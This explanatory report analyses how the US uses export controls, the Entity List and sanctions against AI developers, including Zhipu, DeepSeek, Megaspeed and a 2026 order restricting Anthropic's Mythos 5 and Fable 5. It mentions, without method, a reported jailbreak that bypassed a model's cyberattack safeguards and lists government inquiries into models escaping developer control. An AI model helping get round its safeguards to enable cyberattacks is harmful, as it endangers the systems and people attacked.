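# Treatment of AI developers labelled unsafe under export controls and compute sanctions

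## What does it mean to deny computing power to a named AI developer?

Compute denial means refusing an AI developer the specialised chips it needs, or remote use of them, to limit what it can build. "Compute" is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China as a whole. It also keeps lists of particular companies and institutes, including some AI developers, that may not receive controlled American goods without a licence. Adding a party to such a list is called listing.

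Governments list developers, or threaten to, for different reasons. A developer may work with a rival's military, or be accused of breaking rules, for instance by obtaining smuggled chips. Or a government may judge that the developer's AI is itself dangerous. People use "unsafe" for all three cases, which is unfortunate because what the government has to show, and what the developer could do to fix the problem, depend on the reason.

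### Why chips are the thing to deny

Training a large model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which AI chips are built to do in parallel. Nvidia's H100 chip cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a leading AI project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of such chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

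Very few firms can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs the chips behind roughly two thirds of the AI computing capacity in use. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designed them. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory that goes into each chip, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for etching the silicon. Memory and packaging can be tighter bottlenecks than processor production. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that in 2025 the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both that memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, but only about 12% of advanced processor production.

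A government with influence over a handful of firms can therefore refuse someone chips and expect the refusal to have an effect. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, makes the general argument that compute is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of power; excludable, because a seller can withhold chips; and quantifiable. Training data and algorithms are much harder to withhold. Ansari also points out that chip controls assume someone can check who uses a chip after its sale, but do not themselves provide a way to check. The supply chain is also not quite closed. Huawei, cut off from TSMC, builds AI chips through a separate chain and accounted for about 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025.

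A developer can buy chips or rent time on someone else's, and some of the best-known developers rent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that both owned very little of this hardware. They rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Those three and two other American companies, Meta and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at that date, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A ban on selling chips to OpenAI would have had little effect on it as long as the cloud companies kept renting chips to it.

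### Export controls and sanctions

An export control forbids exporters to send certain goods, software or technology to certain places, people or uses without a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips. A sanction instead targets a state, company or person and restricts dealings with them, whatever the goods. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most American sanctions.

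The Commerce Department's Entity List is an export control that names parties that may not receive controlled items without a licence. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last revised in November 2025) confirm that an American company may still buy from a listed firm, and that a bank may wire money to it if the payment has no connection with an unlawful export. BIS treats such dealings as a red flag, meaning that the American side should check more carefully, but does not prohibit them. The Treasury's main sanctions list, of "Specially Designated Nationals", is far harsher. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) explains that Americans generally may not deal with anyone on it and must freeze any of that party's property they hold, which the party still owns but cannot use.

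Export controls come in several kinds. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, a guide to the Export Administration Regulations, tells an exporter to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. A destination rule depends on where the item is going and applies to everyone there. A use rule depends on what the recipient will do with the item, such as build missiles. A party rule depends on who the recipient is, and it is the only one of the three that can single out one developer.

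Rules aimed at named parties used to be a minor part of export controls. BIS first published the Entity List in 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Pagano's *Contrary to National Security* describes how the list became a central instrument of policy towards China, with 832 additions in the decade to about 2021.

### One order of chips

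Suppose a server maker in California receives an order for 100 servers, each holding eight Nvidia H200 chips. The customer behind the order is an imaginary AI developer called Larkspur.

The seller first checks whether the item is on the Commerce Control List. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About U.S. Export Controls and Economic Sanctions* (2025) explains that unlisted goods generally need no licence unless they are destined for an embargoed country, a barred user or a barred use. H200 servers are on the list, so the seller has further checks to make.

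Crates going to China need a licence. Until January 2026 BIS applied a presumption of denial, meaning it refused unless there was special reason to agree. It now considers chips such as the H200 case by case, on conditions that include independent testing in the United States and safeguards against remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Crates going to Malaysia have needed a licence since 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) imposed the requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass the chips on. This requirement applies whatever Larkspur plans to do with the chips, but a recipient with an American parent company is exempt if the supplier files regular reports.

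If the servers go instead to Larkspur's own building in a European country that none of these destination rules covers, the seller must still find out where Larkspur's ultimate parent has its headquarters. If the headquarters are in Shanghai, the order needs a licence, because the requirement applies to parents in Macau and in the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS introduced this test in November 2023, and Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) reports that the bureau has confirmed it still applies. It is an unusual party rule because it depends on who the recipient is without naming anyone.

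Denying a developer computing power is harder when it rents rather than buys. If a European data-centre company buys the servers and Larkspur, which has a Shanghai parent, uses all the computing time, the chips have crossed a border but have not gone to Larkspur. BIS had long advised that supplying computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology, and much of the industry relied on that advice. Under the November 2026 rule, the seller of the servers needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will give companies from China and the other embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into 758 H100 or H200 chips, which Larkspur's 800 slightly exceed. The seller must obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, and if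 the data centre will not supply them, BIS presumes the seller knew that the threshold would be exceeded.

Whether BIS may do this is not settled. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power, and that Congress has not passed the bill. BIS maintains, however, that its 2023 rules already covered a tenant who takes more than half of a data centre's compute. The new rule, by its terms, does not cover chips in data centres inside the United States.

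Whether the new rule requires a licence depends mostly on which country the tenant comes from, although BIS calls it an end-use control. End use also matters, since no licence is required if the data centre's computing serves only a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products to online shoppers.

If Larkspur is headquartered in Canada, has no foreign parent and has not been named, the European order goes through. If BIS then adds Larkspur to the Entity List, the seller needs a licence for everything Larkspur's entry covers. For many listed parties, this means every item subject to the regulations, including goods that anyone else could buy without a licence. Most licence exceptions no longer apply, and the usual policy is to presume that applications will be denied. Larkspur cannot avoid the requirement by ordering through a middleman, because it applies whether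 Larkspur is the purchaser, an intermediary or the final user.

Listing governs only the supply of items, though, and a developer that rents chips as a tenant receives none. The November 2026 threshold for tenants depends on where they are headquartered, not on whether they are listed. As the rules are worded, a listed Canadian developer would seem to lose the ability to buy chips but might still be able to rent them. BIS could try to close this gap with an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named kind of transaction. The Treasury could close it with a full sanction, which would forbid American cloud companies to deal with Larkspur at all. If Larkspur were American, BIS could not use the Entity List against it, because the list includes no US persons.

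Listing a developer therefore changes least in China, where the United States has done most of its listing. A Chinese laboratory already needs a licence to buy the best chips, so listing mainly makes it less likely to get one and extends the requirement to more goods. A developer in a friendly country can buy freely before it is listed and can hardly buy at all afterwards.

### Ordinary party, security risk or wrongdoer

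A state may regard a developer as an ordinary party, with the same access as anyone else in its position. The state then doesn't have to prove anything about the developer, and there is no developer-specific restriction that could expire or that the developer could ask to have lifted. A state can take this attitude and still impose severe destination rules. An unlisted laboratory in Shanghai cannot freely buy H200s, but this is because of its location, and other businesses there face the same restriction.

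The state may also keep certain goods from a developer because it regards the developer as a security risk, without holding that it has done wrong. To add a party to the Entity List, BIS needs reasonable cause to believe that the party is involved in activities contrary to American interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. BIS says the party need not have broken the export regulations. A listing has no fixed term. The developer can write to the committee of government departments that manages the list and argue for removal, but the restrictions stay in place meanwhile. According to BIS's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), the committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

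Regarding the developer as a wrongdoer means holding it responsible for something it did. Commerce keeps a separate Denied Persons List for parties that have lost their export privileges under the enforcement provisions of the regulations. Punishment ordinarily requires proof of a particular breach and ordinarily ends, and BIS's *The Denied Persons List* notes that denial orders do expire. A firm that broke the law may therefore know the date on which it can buy chips again, while a firm that merely worries the government may not. This difference makes sense if listing is a precaution meant to last as long as the danger, but it would be hard to defend if listing were a punishment.

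Treasury sanctions are hard to classify as either precaution or punishment. OFAC lists some parties for conduct they could stop, but it lists others for their status, such as a role in a certain government, and these parties cannot get off the list by behaving better. The official position, in U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries*, is that the ultimate goal is to change behaviour, not to punish, and that sanctions are not meant to last forever. In the same announcement, Treasury removed 76 outdated entries, including dead people and scrapped ships, so removal is evidently not automatic.

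Officials sometimes mix precaution with blame. In March 2025 BIS listed 12 entities for developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for Chinese users with close ties to the military. The legal finding was one of risk, but Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, described the list as a means to cut off "foreign adversaries seeking to exploit American technology for malign purposes". A developer described this way has some reason to complain, since nobody had to prove the accusation.

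### What a developer receives and what it supplies

A state can restrict the chips a developer uses or the models it produces. The two kinds of restriction are easy to confuse in the United States because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers commodities, software and technology, applies to both. A chip is a commodity, while a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model, can cross a border as a file.

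Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which briefly combined worldwide licence requirements for advanced chips with controls on closed (unpublished) model weights. The government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports. The statute still covers outputs, and in 2026 the government issued an order against the models of Anthropic, an American developer.

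Denying chips to a developer limits the next model it can train but leaves its existing models running. A government that fears what a rival's army will do with more computing power therefore has a reason to withhold chips, but one that fears a model already on the market gains little from doing so, at least in the short run. Restricting that model would limit who may use it, though the developer could still train another. The Entity List restricts only what a listed developer receives and does not stop Americans from buying what it sells.

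Output controls also depend on the developer not publishing its model weights. With a few exceptions, the export regulations do not cover publicly available software and technology. Once the weights are public, little is left to license, and a government that still wants to use export controls against the developer has to return to controlling chips.

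## How does a state decide to put an AI developer on a restricted list?

In the United States, officials from four or five government departments vote on who goes on the Entity List. The developer has no part in the decision, and the public explanation afterwards may be only a sentence or two.

### From a proposal to a vote

The End-User Review Committee decides which developers to list. Commerce chairs it, State, Defense and Energy are members, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the BIS regulation that governs the procedure, lets any of these departments, but nobody else, propose a name. A senator or a competitor who wants a developer listed therefore has to persuade one of them to act.

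The members must vote within 30 days of receiving a proposal, unless they all agree to wait. If four departments vote, adding a name takes three votes, and a tie goes to the more senior Advisory Committee on Export Policy. A department that loses the vote can appeal to that committee, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President.

Removing a developer from the list requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can block removal. The other departments can then escalate the case to higher bodies, which do not need unanimity, but the developer cannot escalate it.

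### What the officials must believe

BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* gives the full wording of the reasonable-cause test. Officials must base their belief on "specific and articulable facts", and they can count a party's past or present activities, or the risk of future ones, against it. The American interests at stake may involve foreign policy or national security.

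Officials must be able to state the facts behind their belief, so a hunch is not enough. But reasonable cause is well short of proof, and the test does not require officials to make those facts public. A party can also meet the test through no fault of its own. If a foreign government persistently keeps American inspectors from checking how a company uses its goods, the company may go on the list even if it was willing to let them in.

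"Contrary to American interests" is a very broad phrase. The regulation gives five examples:

- supporting terrorists
- strengthening the armed forces of a government that the United States has designated a sponsor of terrorism
- making or supplying conventional weapons in a way that harms American interests
- obstructing an inspection
- behaving in a way that creates a risk of export violations

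None of the examples mentions AI, but they are only illustrations, and officials may list a party for something else.

BIS (2008) expanded the reasons for listing beyond the original concern with weapons of mass destruction, and gave listed parties an explicit right to ask for removal. One public commenter called the change "seriously flawed and imprecise" (Moloney, 2025, *BIS Meets Loper Bright*), but BIS replied that the rule was precise enough. In 2023, BIS amended the text to include the protection of human rights worldwide among the foreign policy interests that can justify a listing.

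### Publication, licence terms and removal

The committee's vote to add a name counts as every department's consent to publication. BIS then drafts the entry and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Congress has exempted these rules from the usual duty to announce a proposal and invite comments, so the developer has no right to be heard before it is listed. The committee may also choose to impose the restriction by "is informed" letter, and the restriction then need not appear on the public list.

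Each entry has its own licence terms. AI developers have generally received the usual terms, which are a licence requirement for all items and a presumption of denial. Some entries also have a "footnote 4", which applies the foreign direct product rule to the developer. This rule extends American controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, so a foreign supplier may also need an American licence.

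When a listed developer asks for removal, the departments vote on the request under the same 30-day limit. BIS may remove a developer that has stopped the activities in question and is unlikely to resume them, or that no longer poses a significant risk. The chair must tell the developer the decision and that it is final, but does not have to give reasons. The developer cannot appeal within the department, although some listed companies have gone to court.

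The committee also reviews the whole list every year, according to BIS. Moloney finds that parties seeking removal face long delays in practice, and that listing notices often lack a detailed explanation of why the party is a security concern. Moloney recommends that the committee give listed parties a factual justification and cite the part of the statute it relies on. This seems a modest request, because a developer that does not know which facts the officials relied on can hardly show that they are wrong or out of date.

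### The grounds given for listing AI developers

In January 2025, BIS listed ten companies in the group of Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models that grew out of Tsinghua University. BIS gave its reason in one sentence of the Federal Register notice (2025), which states that the companies advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. BIS required a licence for all items, with a presumption of denial, but did not add footnote 4 to the entries.

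Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. It also said that it had all the core technology it needed and that the listing would not significantly affect its business (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*). BIS did not name a military customer, contract or model, and Zhipu did not rebut anything specific, perhaps because there was nothing specific to rebut.

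BIS did explain at about the same time why it regards advanced AI in general as a military matter. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025), it argued that such AI can make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and can help with radar, signals intelligence and jamming. Much of this would be true of any capable general-purpose model. If developing advanced AI in China is itself enough to advance military modernisation, it is hard to think of a leading Chinese laboratory that would not qualify for listing. If BIS requires something more, it did not identify it in the Zhipu notice.

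BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, in March 2025, this time giving a somewhat fuller reason. According to *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the Academy and a related company had acquired or tried to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence. Both entries carry a presumption of denial and footnote 4.

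The Academy called the listing a "wrong decision without any factual basis" and asked the United States to withdraw it, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). As evidence of its openness, the Academy cited about 200 published models, more than 600 million downloads, and participation in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, 2025).

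I don't think this record settles much, and a better rebuttal would have addressed the alleged purchases. An army can download an open model as easily as anyone else, but releasing a model to everyone is poor evidence that the developer built it for defence. The safety dialogues are irrelevant because BIS had not accused the Academy of building AI carelessly.

In the same notice, BIS listed six subsidiaries of Inspur, a large Chinese cloud-computing and server company, for contributing to the development of supercomputers for military use. BIS had listed the parent, Inspur Group, two years earlier. People in the chip industry were then unsure whether they also had to stop supplying the subsidiaries, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*. The 2025 entries removed that doubt for the six companies. These entries carry footnote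 4 and a policy of denial, which is stricter than a presumption of denial.

The oldest of these cases dates from October 2019, when BIS listed 28 Chinese bodies over the repression of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, not over military concerns. Twenty were police bodies and their affiliates, and eight were companies, including SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, which develop facial-recognition software, and iFlytek, which works on speech recognition. BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) states that the 28 had been implicated in human rights abuses, including mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance, and that the companies had enabled activities contrary to American foreign policy interests. BIS adopted a presumption that it would deny licences for most goods, but agreed to consider a few categories case by case, including some consumer and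 medical products that protect against chemical or biological agents.

Caixin Global (2019) reported that SenseTime urged the United States to re-examine the decision and that Yitu said it would stay in contact with the American government. Megvii told Fortune (2019) that there were "no grounds" for its listing, and that projects in Xinjiang had brought in about 1% of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019.

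Megvii's figures could in principle be checked, but they do not clear the company under the American test, which covers past as well as present involvement. Even a small share of revenue might come from a system that the police used to track people. The figures would matter more in a request for removal, where Megvii could argue that its involvement had ended and was unlikely to resume.

### DeepSeek and the unpublished listings

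The Chinese developer DeepSeek startled the technology industry with a low-cost model in January 2025. Later that year, the committee approved DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and other companies for the Entity List, but BIS did not publish the listings. In June 2026, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the government was holding off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks (*US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, The Straits Times, 2026).

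The allegations against DeepSeek were at least as serious as the published ones against Zhipu. A senior State Department official had told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain advanced American chips illegally through shell companies in South-East Asia. Anthropic and OpenAI had also accused DeepSeek of extracting capabilities from their models. Reuters could not reach DeepSeek for comment. The evidence the committee considered is not public.

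The others waiting to be listed included at least 75 Chinese companies in chipmaking, chipmaking equipment and AI modelling that had gone through the committee, according to one source. Some companies were due for listing because they had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland. Officials had also identified dozens of companies as risks for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

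According to the sources, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese parties because he feared raising tensions with Beijing, which controls much of the supply of rare earth minerals that American defence, car and chip companies need. By June 2026 BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October, the longest gap in more than a decade according to Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, complained that trade policy was overshadowing a critical security tool. BIS did not directly answer questions about the gap, but said it used many tools, including the Entity List, every day.

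China's Foreign Ministry repeated its objection that the United States stretches the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies. Experts quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the delay a positive signal for US-China relations.

The procedure makes this kind of delay easy. The committee has 30 days to vote, but BIS has no deadline for publishing the result. Commerce can keep DeepSeek off the list by doing nothing, whereas removing it once listed would require every department to agree. Such inaction seems to conflict with section 744.11, under which BIS "will implement" the section in accordance with the committee's decisions. But the same section provides only that parties who meet the test "may" be added, and the test refers to foreign policy interests. A government lawyer could reasonably argue that avoiding a quarrel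 with China is one of those interests.

If the Reuters account is right, however, risk alone does not determine which developers are listed. If it did, DeepSeek would have been listed in 2025, because the committee had already judged that it met the test. The administration might reply that losing access to rare earths would harm American security more than leaving DeepSeek off the list. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about relations with China rather than about DeepSeek.

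A supplier can therefore infer very little from a developer's absence from the list. This matters more for obscure companies, as one of the sources noted of the drone suppliers, whose business American sellers may know nothing about. It matters less for DeepSeek, which every chip seller has heard of and which already needs a licence for the best chips because it is in China.

Another consequence is that similar developers get different treatment depending on when officials consider them. Zhipu and the Beijing Academy went on the list in early 2025, but DeepSeek, approved later that year, did not. DeepSeek is better off for it, but it cannot use the removal procedure to answer the accusations officials have made through the press, because only a listed party may ask for removal.

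A state can also remove organisations from the list for diplomatic reasons. In the same notice that listed Zhipu, BIS removed three Indian nuclear organisations after a review. Its published explanation is mostly about energy cooperation and the American partnership with India, and hardly mentions any change in what the three organisations do. A developer in a friendly country may therefore have a way off the list that is not open to Zhipu, however Zhipu behaves.

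In late November 2026, BIS added companies to its restricted list for the first time since October 2025, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. It listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China, and six others. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* places all seven in Singapore, Thailand or Malaysia, so DeepSeek is not among them. Critics had been attacking the delay over Megaspeed for some time, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly blamed Commerce because it "had the pen".

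### The Pentagon's list and Treasury sanctions

The Defense Department keeps its own list of "Chinese military companies", known as the 1260H list. *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to list of firms* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) explains that a company qualifies if it operates directly or indirectly in the United States and the Pentagon assesses that it contributes to China's military or defence industrial base. A listed company may lose American defence contracts and some research funding, but the list does not itself stop anyone from selling it chips.

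The Pentagon can meet this test without showing that a company has worked for the army. In June 2026 it added Alibaba and Baidu, both major AI developers, because of their affiliation with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the country's technology industry. According to Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist*, the argument was that their commercial work supports the defence industrial base, given Beijing's policy of making private companies cooperate with the armed forces. *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reported that both companies strongly reject the label.

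An affiliation with an industry ministry is weak grounds for calling a firm a "military company". A large Chinese technology firm can hardly avoid dealing with the ministry that oversees its industry, so it is unclear what Alibaba or Baidu could change to get off the list.

The Pentagon's list and Commerce's Entity List need not agree. CXMT is on the Pentagon's list, but Commerce held back its Entity List entry, along with those of other companies. The Pentagon lists Alibaba as a military company, while BIS has listed only one Alibaba unit, in Singapore, and for a different reason. The notice cites a "significant risk" of the unit diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users (quoted in Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). Alibaba denies that it has ever diverted restricted chips.

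The timing of the Pentagon's list also seems to depend partly on politics. The department published an earlier version in February 2026 and withdrew it within minutes. Bloomberg News later reported that the White House had called before the withdrawal.

Many Treasury sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, under which the President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from outside the United States. An executive order then sets out what kinds of people or companies the Treasury may sanction, and the Treasury decides who fits. To sanction a developer, the Treasury has to show that the developer meets the criteria in the order, which vary a good deal between orders. It does not have to show that the developer is itself an extraordinary threat, because the emergency concerns a general situation, such as a war or a weapons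 programme.

### Listings outside the United States

The European Union has sanctioned developers of facial-recognition software on grounds much like those that BIS used in 2019. In July 2023 it imposed human rights sanctions on two Russian companies, NtechLab and Tevian, because the authorities in Moscow had used their technology against protesters. The sanctions freeze the companies' assets and forbid people in the EU to provide them with funds or economic resources. Every member state must agree to a listing, so any one government can block it. In the United States, a single department can block a company's removal from the list but not its addition.

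Britain restricts named foreign companies mainly through sanctions. Japan's trade ministry publishes a list of foreign buyers, originally because of concerns about weapons of mass destruction. Neither country is known to have listed a developer of large AI models.

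## Has any developer been restricted because its AI was judged unsafe?

No government appears to have refused a developer chips because it judged the developer's AI to be dangerous in itself. The closest case is a June 2026 US order that required Anthropic, for eighteen days, to obtain a licence before giving foreigners access to its two most capable models. The order controlled who could use the models and did not affect Anthropic's supply of computing power.

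### What "unsafe" has meant in practice

American officials and legislators have raised at least five different concerns for which an AI company could be labelled "unsafe". Only two of them, the company's military ties and the risk that it will pass chips on to others, have led the government to restrict a named company's access to chips.

| Worry | Example | What the government did | Did it restrict chips? |
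|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to a rival's military | Zhipu, Beijing Academy of AI (2025) | Entity List | Yes |
| Likely to pass chips on | Megaspeed (November 2026) | Entity List | Yes |
| Insecure or easily misused | Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) | Licence requirement for the models | No |
| Insecure or easily misused | DeepSeek (October 2026) | Ban on use by civilian federal agencies, mainly over data | No |
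| Unreliable to a government customer | Anthropic (February and March 2026) | Supply-chain-risk designation | No |
| Models escaping their developer's control | OpenAI, Meta (July and August 2026) | Inquiries and letters | No |

BIS listed Zhipu and the Beijing Academy because it believed they had helped China's armed forces. Safer models would not have kept them off the list, since an army presumably wants AI that works reliably.

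The worry about Megaspeed has even less to do with the quality of anyone's AI. The company supplies computing power to Chinese firms from chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips, because its entry lacks footnote 4 and TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate rule already extends American controls to advanced AI chips made anywhere in the world. If so, the listing matters because Megaspeed's licence applications now face a presumption of denial.

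Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk concerned its dealings with the government as a customer, and came with a ban on defence contractors doing business with the company (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

The State Department has also sanctioned an AI firm for alleged theft. In October 2026 it sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, founded by the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, and four connected entities, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). An American court had convicted Ding in January of stealing AI trade secrets, but an August ruling overturned part of the conviction. The sanctions do not depend on whether Zhisuan's AI is dangerous.

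### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was good at hacking and had held it back from wide release. On 9 June 2026 it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

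A researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a "jailbreak", a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Amazon's chief executive passed the report to officials.

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. He required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). "Foreign person" includes people in the United States who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, so the order applied to some of Anthropic's staff. Commerce has often sent such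 letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The reason Lutnick gave for the order was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter lacked specific details and that the company understood the government to be worried about the jailbreak. Both explanations can be true, because a foreign intelligence service could exploit weak safeguards as easily as a criminal could.

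The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that it could turn the model into a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes a researcher who reviewed the findings as saying that the testers had only asked what people defending a computer system would normally ask.

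The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, leaves open both that the security concern was legitimate and that the response was misguided or disproportionate. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make safeguards that nobody can bypass, but even if that is true, this bypass may have been serious. The company's point about other models is stronger, because if rival models could do the same thing unaided, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners would have protected very little.

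### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5 stayed restricted even though it was the version with more safeguards. This makes some sense, since Fable 5 was meant for the general public, while the government had chosen every organisation that would receive Mythos 5.

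On the same day, OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The government got this result without a licence requirement, but the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier had shown what might happen to a developer that refused.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the next day with new filters that block more cybersecurity tasks and divert some ordinary coding requests to an older model. It also promised the government access to future models before release, information about jailbreaks and resources for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) does not establish which changes persuaded officials. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in July Mythos 5 was still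 available only to approved American institutions, and that the government published nothing about the episode in the Federal Register.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that the order was based on a phone call and said the government had assessed the risks itself. The procedure was therefore much looser than the one for the Entity List. This also helped Anthropic in the end, because Lutnick could lift the order without the unanimous vote needed to remove a developer from the list.

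Anthropic kept its computing power throughout. Lutnick's letter covered transfers of two finished models, so cloud companies could still rent chips to Anthropic, and it could keep training new models. If the problem was a flaw in a model already on the market, Lutnick was right to restrict transfers, since denying Anthropic more chips would have left Fable 5 online.

### Is answering a foreigner's question an export?

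American export rules apply when someone sends a controlled item abroad or "releases" controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. The second case, known as a deemed export, counts as an export to that person's home country. A user of Fable 5 exchanges text with Anthropic's computers but never receives the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling this a release of the model would be a considerable stretch.

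BIS's earlier statements make the order harder to defend. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS advised in cloud computing opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. The House of Representatives passed the remote access bill, which is still pending, in January 2026. This suggests that its members also thought BIS lacked the power, though legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

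The order was easier to defend where it concerned foreign employees who work with the weights themselves, since giving someone the weights probably does release technology. But Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

Lutnick cited two legal powers, and lawyers found both choices odd. One, the export regulation 15 CFR 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to every foreigner everywhere, including civilians from countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' hacking abilities gave some basis for concern about military use, but finds no precedent for imposing a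 worldwide licence requirement on that basis.

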